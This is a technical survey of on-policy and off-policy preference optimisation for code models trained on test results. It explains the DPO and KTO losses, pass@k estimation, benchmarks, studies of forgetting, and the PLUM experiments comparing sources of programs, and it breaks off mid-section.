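# On-policy and off-policy preference optimisation from execution feedback in code generation

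## Background: programs from the model itself or from another model, labelled by running them

Preference optimisation from execution feedback trains a language model to write programs. A computer runs candidate programs against tests and marks each one right or wrong. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make right programs more probable and wrong ones less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and is viewed here as a probability distribution over programs for a given problem. Candidate programs are on-policy data if the policy wrote them, and off-policy data if they came from anywhere else, such as a different model, human programmers or a much older copy of the policy.

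In *PLUM*, a training method for code models, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) adopted the view from earlier research that "on-policy data is the key to successful preference learning". If this holds for code, successful training depends on programs sampled from the policy itself. Sampling from a large model is slow, and the policy can supply correct programs only for problems it already sometimes solves. Another model's programs, by contrast, may already exist and may include solutions the policy would never have found.

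### From a problem to a preference pair

A language model writes a program one token (a short fragment of text) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and what it has written so far, then picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of the whole program is the product of its token probabilities. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) write this as π(y|x), for a program y and a problem x, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. Because tokens are picked at random, the same problem can give different programs on different tries. Raising a setting called temperature makes the programs vary more by giving less likely tokens a greater chance of being picked.

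A test suite is a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should produce. In the usual formalism, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, each test returns 0 or 1, the program's pass rate is the average over tests, and its label is 1 only if it passes every test. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests therefore gets the same label as one that crashes at once. The pass rate distinguishes these two programs, but Li, Liu and colleagues found that using it as the reward did not reliably improve final performance over the all-or-nothing label.

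Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, turned labels into preference pairs by sampling eight programs per problem, running them all, and picking one passing and one failing program at random. This gave them roughly 3,000 pairs. A problem gives no pair if all eight programs pass or all eight fail, which often excludes hard problems. For example, if the policy succeeds on one try in twenty, eight samples contain a passing program only about a third of the time.

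### The DPO and KTO losses

Both losses rest on one quantity, the log-ratio

r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to program y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the policy as it stood before this stage of training. At the start, then, r is zero for every program. It turns positive for programs that training has made more probable and negative for programs it has made less probable.

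Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each problem x with a passing program y⁺ and a failing program y⁻, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β r(x, y⁺) − β r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over all pairs. Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that governs how far the policy may drift from the reference model. In each update, the pairs that the policy's log-ratios currently put in the wrong order count for most.

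The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the gap between the two programs' log-ratios, so it can fall even when the passing program becomes less probable. Before training, the loss on any pair is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.626 if training doubles the passing program's probability and halves the failing one's. It falls to the same value if the passing program's probability halves and the failing one's drops to an eighth of its initial value.

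Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) drops the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each program needs only a good or bad label of its own:

L_KTO = λ_D [ 1 − σ( β (r(x, y) − z₀) ) ] if y passes

L_KTO = λ_U [ 1 − σ( β (z₀ − r(x, y)) ) ] if y fails

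The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable (passing) and undesirable (failing) programs count. The reference point z₀ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over outputs sampled from the policy. It measures how far the policy has moved overall. If training raises the probability of a passing program through a broad change that also shifts the policy on other outputs, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it by pairing outputs in a batch with the wrong prompts, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

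Failing programs can far outnumber passing ones on hard problems. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting the weights so that λ_D times the number of passing examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of failing ones. With ten failures for every pass and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. In KTO, a program whose log-ratio is very far from z₀ in either direction also has almost no effect on the update. This protects against mislabelled programs but risks ignoring hard ones that the policy needed to learn.

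Neither loss specifies where the programs come from, and both can run over a stored dataset. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), both reinforcement learning algorithms, include sampling in the training loop. The policy generates programs, the tests determine each program's reward, the algorithm updates the weights, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts such methods with older ones that learn from stored samples. A program's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward. The update pushes the policy to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO estimates the expected reward with a value model, another large network trained alongside the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of programs for one problem, subtracts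 the group's mean reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 programs pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing program has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update. Both algorithms also limit how far a single batch can move the policy, and many implementations add a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

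### Three things that "on-policy" can mean

The literature uses "on-policy" loosely. At least three properties of the data are involved, and it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

On-policy and off-policy training can differ in which model wrote the programs. Miao and colleagues compare on-policy DPO, where the policy wrote them, with off-policy DPO, where another model did. The rest of the training is the same.

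Another is policy lag: how many weight updates separate the copy that wrote the programs from the copy now learning from them. In reinforcement learning papers "off-policy" often refers to this, and the stale author is the same model a little earlier. Li, Liu and colleagues avoid lag altogether. In their "strict on-policy" regime the current policy writes 16 programs for each of 64 problems, the algorithm uses them for a single update, and then it discards them. Compare Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, who also describe their candidate programs as on-policy. They sampled eight candidates per problem from the starting model, once, before training. For one of their models, DeepSeek-Coder, this gave 6,573 training examples, which they used in batches of 16 for one pass, so by the end the policy was learning from a copy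 of itself about 410 updates old. (Updates are a rough measure of distance. At a very low learning rate, 410 of them may change little.)

Methods also differ in whether they sample new programs during training. Online training does, while offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats these as two ends of a scale. It describes a "semi-online" DPO, in which the copy of the model used for sampling is updated to match the policy only at intervals, and reports that this comes close to fully online training. The algorithm in Zhang and colleagues has a single parameter for the interval between policy updates, so the same procedure can run offline, online or in between.

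The common methods fall out as follows.

| Method | Who wrote the programs | Policy lag | Fresh programs during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on given solutions | People or another model | Does not apply | No |
| DPO or KTO on another model's programs | Another model | Does not apply | No |
| DPO or KTO on one-off samples from the starting model | The policy, before training | Starts at zero, grows to the length of the run | No |
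| Iterative DPO | The policy, at the start of each round | Starts at zero, grows to the length of a round | Between rounds |
| PPO and GRPO | The policy, now or very recently | Zero or a few updates | Yes, for every batch |

These are typical cases, but an algorithm's name does not determine whether its training data are on-policy. SFT, which trains a model to reproduce example programs, becomes on-policy in authorship if the examples are the model's own passing programs. Miao and colleagues use this variant, rejection sampling fine-tuning, as a baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO entirely on stored data. Rafailov and colleagues began their DPO recipe by sampling from the reference model, which is on-policy in authorship, but added that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets. They also presented DPO as removing the need to sample during training,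 but iterative and online DPO reintroduce that sampling.

Comparing DPO on another model's programs with PPO therefore changes authorship, lag, resampling and the loss all at once. If PPO performs better, the comparison cannot show which of these changes was responsible. Outside code, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found a clear advantage for online methods that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained. In code, tests can label any number of new programs without a human judge, which makes cleaner comparisons practical.

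One more source of outside help escapes all three properties. The tests often come from another model even when the programs do not. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reference solution and tests for each problem, kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and then ran the policy's own programs against them. The policy never trained on GPT-4's solutions, yet GPT-4's grasp of each problem still reached it through the labels. Nechnech and colleagues likewise had a strong code model write tests for the individual functions inside a program, and took the tests for the whole program from existing datasets. "The model taught itself" is thus usually too strong a description of on-policy training. A comparison that uses the same tests for both sources of programs at least holds this help constant. (Tests can also be wrong, whoever writes them.)

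### Pass@1 and pass@k

The standard measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single program solves. One could estimate pass@k by drawing exactly k programs per problem and checking whether any passes, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n instead, count the number c that pass, and compute

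pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failing programs.

With n = 20, c = 1 and k = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 programs from the 20, and 92,378 of them leave out the one that passes. So pass@10 is 0.5, because the passing program is equally likely to be in the chosen half or the other half. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k from the observed success rate, as 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, is biased. Here the observed rate is 0.05, and the estimate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, which is too low.

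Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k, which matters when judging what training has achieved. For example, if two models each write 20 programs for each of two problems, one might solve the first problem with 10 programs and never solve the second, while the other solves each problem with 5. Both have a pass@1 of 0.25, but their pass@10 values are about 0.50 and 0.98. At large k, pass@k is called coverage because it approximates the share of problems that a model can solve at all. The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help more when only one has to succeed. Some papers report pass@1 from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so tests one program per problem.

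Competition programming uses a stricter variant of pass@k called n@k, in which the system samples k programs, submits n of them without seeing the hidden tests, and succeeds if any of the n is correct. For example, "10@1k" allows ten submissions chosen from a thousand samples.

### The benchmarks

Six collections of problems recur. HumanEval, released by Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. In each problem, the model has to write one function from a short description. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is similar in difficulty, and Miao and colleagues use a version with 500 problems. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the same problems but add dozens of times more tests.

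APPS is harder. It has 5,000 training and 5,000 test problems, most of which require a complete program that reads input and prints output. CodeContests has 13,328 training, 117 validation and 165 test problems from programming competitions, along with correct and incorrect human submissions. Every test problem appeared online later than all the training data. LiveCodeBench records when each problem was published, so researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. The release that Li, Liu and colleagues use has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. BigCodeBench Hard is the difficult subset of a collection of practical tasks that use many software libraries. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that Nechnech and colleagues start from scores 68.9% on HumanEval but 5.4% on BigCodeBench Hard.

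### A short history

Training on test results is older than DPO. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for programming competitions that was trained on both correct and incorrect human submissions. Each training prompt included a line labelling the submission as correct or incorrect, and at test time the label was always "correct". AlphaCode also sampled up to a million programs per problem and discarded about 99% of them for failing the example tests in the problem statement. It used these programs only to choose what to submit, not for training.

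In the same year, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did train the model on its own programs. The reward was +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for code that would not compile. A second network, the critic, learned to predict these outcomes and assigned credit to individual tokens. The trained model solved just over 2% of APPS problems with one program per problem and over 20% with a thousand.

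After DPO appeared in 2023, Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Miao and colleagues each replaced its human judgements with test results in 2024. They disagreed sharply about how well DPO works for code. Researchers also used reinforcement learning during this period. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Llama 3.1 models that could make up to three attempts at a problem. The models read error messages from a public set of tests between attempts, and the reward depended on a private set as well. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on the CodeContests test problems rose from 27.5% to 40.1%.

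Reinforcement learning with test rewards became common practice during 2025 and 2026, and in May 2026 Li, Liu and colleagues called it "a standard post-training recipe". Preference losses are still used alongside it. In an August 2026 paper, Nechnech and colleagues trained with KTO on programs sampled once from the starting model.

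## Why it could matter which model wrote the programs

On-policy data is worth using only if its benefits justify the extra work of sampling it. The simplest argument for it is that it contains failures the policy is likely to repeat, whereas data from another model may contain failures the policy would never have made.

### Learning from likely mistakes

Suppose a policy can write only five programs for some problem. Programs D and E come from another model, and the policy would almost never write them. The table gives each program's probability before and after one training step on a preference pair, with the passing program named first.

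| Program | Result | At the start | After a step on (A, B) | After a step on (D, E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.1000 | 0.3430 | 0.1000 |
| B | buggy | 0.6000 | 0.2785 | 0.5999 |
| C | buggy | 0.2998 | 0.3783 | 0.2998 |
| D | correct | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| E | buggy | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| pass@1 | | 0.1001 | 0.3431 | 0.1003 |

Here each program has its own adjustable score, called a logit. Its probability is e raised to that logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the five programs' logits. The DPO loss contains only the difference between two log-probabilities, so the sum cancels, and a gradient step changes only the pair's two logits, by equal amounts in opposite directions. Each step in the table raises the winner's logit by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1. With β = 0.1, both steps reduce the loss on their pair from 0.693 to 0.598, but the first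 raises pass@1 from about 0.10 to 0.34 and the second hardly changes it. For D alone to bring pass@1 to 0.34, its logit would have to rise by about 8.

On-policy sampling produces the useful pair without a deliberate search. Eight samples from this policy include at least one correct program 57% of the time, and a failing program picked at random is B two-thirds of the time.

A real language model computes every program's probability from the same weights, rather than giving each program its own logit, so a step that makes D more likely also makes similar programs more likely. If D and A both handle an empty list correctly, training on D can also make A more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the other, with almost no effect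 on an independently written third answer, though the probabilities of closely similar answers can move together. This is why networks learn from another model's pairs. For example, the DeepSeek-Coder model that Nechnech and colleagues trained on Qwen's programs did slightly better on HumanEval than the one trained on DeepSeek-Coder's own programs, though worse on harder benchmarks.

Training on the policy's own mistakes also adds less than the example first suggests. If we ignore D and E, which are negligible, and average the DPO step over all the pairs the policy would produce, A's logit rises by 1, B's falls by 0.67 and C's falls by 0.33. SFT on A alone changes the same logits by +0.9, −0.6 and −0.3. The direction is identical because making A more probable already takes probability from B and C in proportion to what they had. The same is true on average of a network's first update on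 a given problem, since the gradient of log π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. So at the start of training, a policy gains little from contrasting its successes with its failures instead of just imitating the successes. The two methods' updates differ later, as DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

### Fresh samples and negative gradients

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies on-policy sampling separately from the "negative gradient", which is any part of an objective that explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. DPO and PPO have a negative gradient, while SFT on preferred responses does not.

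The experiments varied how on-policy the training was by changing the number of samples drawn before each round of updates, while keeping the batch size fixed. When more samples are drawn, the later updates in a round learn from samples generated by an older version of the model. The experiments therefore varied this policy lag, not which model wrote the programs.

The first experiments used an artificial problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. The reference model rarely picked the best tokens in one version and often picked them in the other. Fresher samples sped up learning in both, but stale ones did much more harm in the first. The next experiments rewarded language models for the length of their answers. Fresh samples helped when the shortest answers earned the most, but freshness hardly mattered when answers near the dataset's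 average length did, because the policy already wrote such answers. Fresh samples gave the same benefit with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions with simulated human preferences.

This seems to favour on-policy data for hard programming problems, where the policy rarely writes correct programs. But in the length task, a slightly shorter answer gets a slightly higher reward, so the policy can improve in small steps towards answers it never wrote at first, whereas all-or-nothing labels for code don't reward partial progress.

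To test negative gradients, Tajwar and colleagues compared methods on fixed datasets with no fresh sampling. DPO and a close variant beat methods that only imitate good responses, again mainly where good responses were rare. Adding to one of the imitation methods a term that makes bad responses less likely closed most of the gap. Combining negative gradients with fresh sampling worked better still on the length tasks whose best answers were far from the reference model's, where DPO on fresh samples beat both offline DPO and PPO.

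Their explanation uses two ways of measuring how far the policy p is from an ideal distribution q. The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q, and the reverse one averages log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. SFT on a fixed set of good responses minimises a forward divergence, and reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples minimises a reverse one. For a table of independent logits and a learning rate η, one step changes the logit of response x by

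forward: η [ q(x) − p(x) ]

reverse: η p(x) [ log( q(x)/p(x) ) + KL(p‖q) ]

The factor p(x) in the second line greatly shrinks the update for unlikely programs. Suppose the ideal distribution over the five programs gives A and D 0.45 each, B and C 0.04 each, and E 0.02. A forward step raises A's logit by 0.35η and D's by 0.45η, while a reverse step raises them by 0.36η and 0.001η. Reverse objectives are called mode-seeking because they concentrate probability on good responses that the policy already produces. Tajwar and colleagues consider this an advantage because it raises the average reward quickly. For code it should help pass@1 more than coverage, because a reverse step barely raises D's logit.

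### When DPO lowers the passing program too

The DPO loss can fall while the passing program becomes less probable, as the arithmetic in the Background section showed. This cannot happen in the five-program table, so the cause must be the shared weights.

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the passing and failing programs. A DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. To first order, the passing program's log-probability then changes in proportion to

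|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

which is negative whenever g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². In other words, the passing program loses probability when the two gradients point in similar directions and the failing program's is the larger. The gap between the two programs still grows, because it changes in proportion to |g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative. For independent logits the first expression comes to 1 − π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x), which is never negative either.

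*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives a more detailed proof along these lines, tracing the fall to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Correct and buggy programs can be very similar. If they differ only in that one has "<" where the other has "<=", everything before that symbol cancels out of the gradient. The text after it is the same in both programs and has almost the same context, but training pushes its probability up in one and down in the other. The paper adds that almost any such fall is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct, which is usually the case for programming problems.

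The effect is common in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell, in training and on held-out test data. Tajwar and colleagues saw both fall for their 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the log-probability of preferred responses rose for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from many chat models. They think the larger model benefited from more distinct pairs, such as an answer from GPT-4 set against one from GPT-3.5. If so, that is a modest argument against on-policy data, because two programs from the same policy are more likely to be near-copies.

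According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability can move to other bad outputs, especially those that were likely to begin with. In the toy example, the step on (A, B) raised the probability of program C from 0.30 to 0.38, although no pair contained C. Online training can catch this, since C will turn up in the next batch of samples. The benefit is small in the toy example, where a second step on (A, B) brings pass@1 to 0.66 and a step on the new pair (A, C) instead brings it to 0.69.

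### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can also damage its existing skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare each method at its best. As performance on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all their old skills, while the SFT models lost many of theirs.

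GRPO differs from SFT both in learning from the model's own outputs and in lowering the probability of wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as training went on, and behaved like GRPO. The other, a relative of DPO called SimPO, trained on right and wrong answers from outside sources and behaved like SFT. The difference in behaviour therefore came from the source of the data rather than from the negative gradient on wrong answers.

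They explain this by the model's distance from where it started. Many output distributions solve a task perfectly, and training a policy only on its own correct outputs moves it towards the one closest to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In the five-program example, that target is A with probability 0.999 and D with 0.001, at a divergence of 2.3 from the policy. Training only on D gives a target at a divergence of 9.2. In a small image-classification network, divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting very well (R² = 0.96), and in language models fairly well (0.71). For the small network, they could also calculate which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the starting model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this account, therefore, staying close to the starting model protects old skills, and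 sampling from the policy is one way to do that.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap. It was largest for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. SFT on a bigger model's answers gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model made little difference in most cases. They also tested SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a great deal when all the answers were collected before training, but it forgot little when new ones were collected at the start of each epoch. This suggests that training on a model's own answers limits forgetting only if the answers are fairly recent.

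However, Chen, Razin and colleagues found cases where the divergence failed to predict forgetting. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models that had drifted equally far kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a token-level explanation based on "confident conflicts", where the model is nearly sure of one token but the training text contains another. These conflicts are frequent in outside data but rare in a model's own samples, and leaving them out of the loss greatly reduced forgetting. Outside text can cause harm even when it is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, for a simple classifier, fitting the style of correct examples can be enough to shift decisions learned earlier.

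Two papers from late 2026 dispute the whole picture. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the Llama experiment on MMLU with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then matched GRPO on MMLU and forgot essentially nothing. In a tool-use experiment, similar changes cost 1 point on the new task and saved 9 points on the old ones. (Chen, Razin and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, on the model's own answers, and found that it learned too little. The smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same number of epochs, may account for the difference.)

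Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran a cleaner comparison using distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. They varied which model wrote the text and held the rest of the training fixed. The best accuracy on the target tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Whichever model wrote the text, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Training on the student's own (on-policy) text did help students generalise to harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but that advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

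The later experiments are better controlled, and they suggest that the learning rate is the main cause of forgetting. On-policy training still seems to tolerate a badly chosen learning rate better, which is a modest practical reason to generate fresh samples. The evidence is indirect for code, since none of these experiments trained a model on programs labelled by tests.

### Problems that the policy almost never solves

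All the arguments for on-policy data assume that the policy sometimes succeeds. Few of the problems it has most to learn from will appear in the data, because it rarely solves them. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance of any success in 20 samples is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 1,000 such problems, a researcher would generate 20,000 programs and get preference pairs for about 20 problems. Reaching an even chance of at least one success on a single problem would take nearly 700 samples.

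*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states the difficulty as a theorem: DPO does not change the probability of a good response that never appears in the preference data. Taken literally, this is too strong. In the five-program example, the step on (A, B) raises D's probability slightly because the probabilities must sum to one. In a network, the shared weights would move it further, but no term in the loss directly raises it.

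Another model's programs can supply the missing solution, but the choice of loss then matters. Pairing D with the policy's own mistake B raises pass@1 to 0.16, almost entirely because A becomes more likely as B becomes less likely. On a hard problem the policy has no correct program like A, and D's logit has to rise by about 7 before the policy writes D one time in ten. SFT suits this case better than mode-seeking methods because it raises a program's logit in proportion to one minus the program's current probability, so the increase is largest for programs the policy rarely writes. This suggests imitating outside solutions first, then switching to the policy's own samples once it succeeds often enough to learn from them.

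### Evidence from chat models

In 2025, Sun et al. and Pan et al. each tested when on-policy data help DPO. Both studied general chat alignment and used a model trained to imitate human preferences to judge the responses, and neither ran any programs.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds. Each round used either the policy's own answers or static answers from UltraFeedback. One judge, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The score is the length-corrected percentage of answers that beat reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

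| Model | Score at the start | Gain from static data | Gain from own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on static data | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

On-policy data was about three times as effective as static data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After Zephyr had been trained for one round on static data, on-policy data became the more effective of the two for it as well.

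Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model knows too little about what makes a good answer to find one by sampling, and it needs varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits most from high-quality examples, which it can by then produce itself. To check that these qualities matter apart from authorship, they trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama-3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. At the start, these gave 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers. After a round on static data they gave 8.6, well above the 3.0 from more static data but below the 12.5 from its own. (Without the correction for length, the last two sources of data finished level.)

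The account would be circular if a model's stage could only be identified by which data worked better, so Sun and colleagues propose a separate test. The judge compares the policy's answers with the static ones, and if the static ones win more often, the model is still in the first stage. The test correctly predicted nearly all of their DPO results, including those for two further small models. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, predicting that on-policy data would work better when static data still did. An equivalent test for code would be easy to run, by checking whether programs from the policy or from the other source solve more problems. The result could well differ between easy and hard problems for the same policy.

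Pan and colleagues asked which half of a preference pair matters more. They sorted responses to each prompt into five levels of quality and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from the second-lowest level to the highest raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred response was always the best one, changing the rejected response only moved the score between 33.6 and 36.5. Training on fixed good responses paired with fresh rejected ones from the policy scored 37.6, close to the 35.8 from SFT on the good responses alone. The results are similar because the effects of pushing down responses drawn from the policy's own distribution nearly cancel out on average, as in the five-program example.

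Test results leave less room for such differences in quality, because every passing program gets the same label. Sources can still differ in which problems they have a passing program for, and an outside source has the advantage there. Pan and colleagues still found on-policy responses useful as a supplement. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the policy added 4.9 points when the preferred responses were good and 1.9 when they were poor.

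## PLUM: one training recipe with six sources of programs

Zhang and colleagues ran an early direct test of on-policy data in code. They trained four code models with the same recipe but varied the source of the programs, which came from the policy itself, one of four other models, or automatic mutation of the policy's correct programs. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are outdated, but the differences between sources are still relevant to comparing on-policy and off-policy data.

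### From question to training data

PLUM takes its questions from existing instruction datasets, mainly OSS-Instruct, a collection of 75,000 coding tasks that GPT-3.5 wrote. PLUM doesn't use the dataset's solutions. For each of 1,500 randomly chosen questions, GPT-4 writes three responses, each with a reference solution, starter code that fixes the function's name and inputs, and a set of tests. PLUM drops the roughly 36% of responses whose solutions fail their own tests. Each question ends up with three to five tests on average.

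The policy then generates 20 programs per question at temperature 1, or 50 for Evol-Instruct, a dataset with less clear instructions. PLUM throws out programs that contain syntax errors or will not run. It labels the rest by running the tests and discards any question with no passing program.

KTO trains on all the labelled programs. For DPO, PLUM trims the larger class to the size of the smaller one and randomly pairs passing programs with failing ones. If 7 of the 20 programs for a question pass, 11 fail and 2 do not run, KTO gets 18 examples and DPO gets 7 pairs. Training makes three passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, using low-rank adaptation, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the main experiments, the policy generates all its programs before training starts.

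### Own programs against other models' programs

For the off-policy runs, Zhang and colleagues had another model write the programs and repeated the procedure with KTO. The table gives pass@1 averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions. Magicoder-DS and Magicoder-S-DS are fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder.

| Source of programs | CodeQwen1.5-Chat | DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | Magicoder-DS | Magicoder-S-DS |
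|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.8 | 71.8 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| The policy itself | 79.3 | 76.2 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 78.4 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 78.1 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| Codestral-22B | 77.3 | 74.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 73.8 |
| The policy, with mutated programs as the failing ones | 73.9 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 71.6 |

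Each of the four models did best with its own programs, but for three of them the lead over the best other source was only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Solving one more HumanEval problem, under both the original and the extended tests, raises this average by 0.3. The fourth model, Magicoder-DS, had a larger lead of 2.3 points.

Comparing on-policy data with the best of four sources puts it at a slight disadvantage, because nobody knows in advance which source will be best. The policy's own programs beat the average of the four by 1.1 to 2.8 points. The consistency across models is also some evidence for on-policy data, although three of the four models descend from DeepSeek-Coder and are not independent trials.

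Training on another model's programs gives most of the benefit of training on the policy's own. All 16 runs on another model's programs improved on the starting model. Their average gain was 2.3 points, about 59% of the 4.0 points gained with the policy's own programs. With the best other source, the share was around 90% or more for three models and about half for Magicoder-DS.

Training on another model's answers helped less in a later test outside code. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter one. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, whereas training on the larger model's own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings.

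In PLUM, the choice of loss mattered about as much as the source of the programs. With Magicoder-S-DS, KTO on programs from any of the four other models scored higher (73.8 to 75.8) than DPO on the policy's own programs (73.4). With Magicoder-DS, switching from KTO to DPO on its own programs lowered the score by 3.7 points, more than switching to the best other source did. CodeQwen1.5 was the exception, since DPO on its own programs gave the highest score of all, 79.6. DPO was also trained on fewer programs than KTO because of the trimming, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

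### Why the larger models were not better teachers

The two larger source models are clearly better at writing code. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) lists HumanEval scores of 81.1 for both Codestral-22B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B, against 70.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports 65.2 for its 1.3-billion-parameter model. Yet DeepSeek-Coder-33B was the worst of the four outside sources for three of the trained models, though it was the best for CodeQwen1.5.

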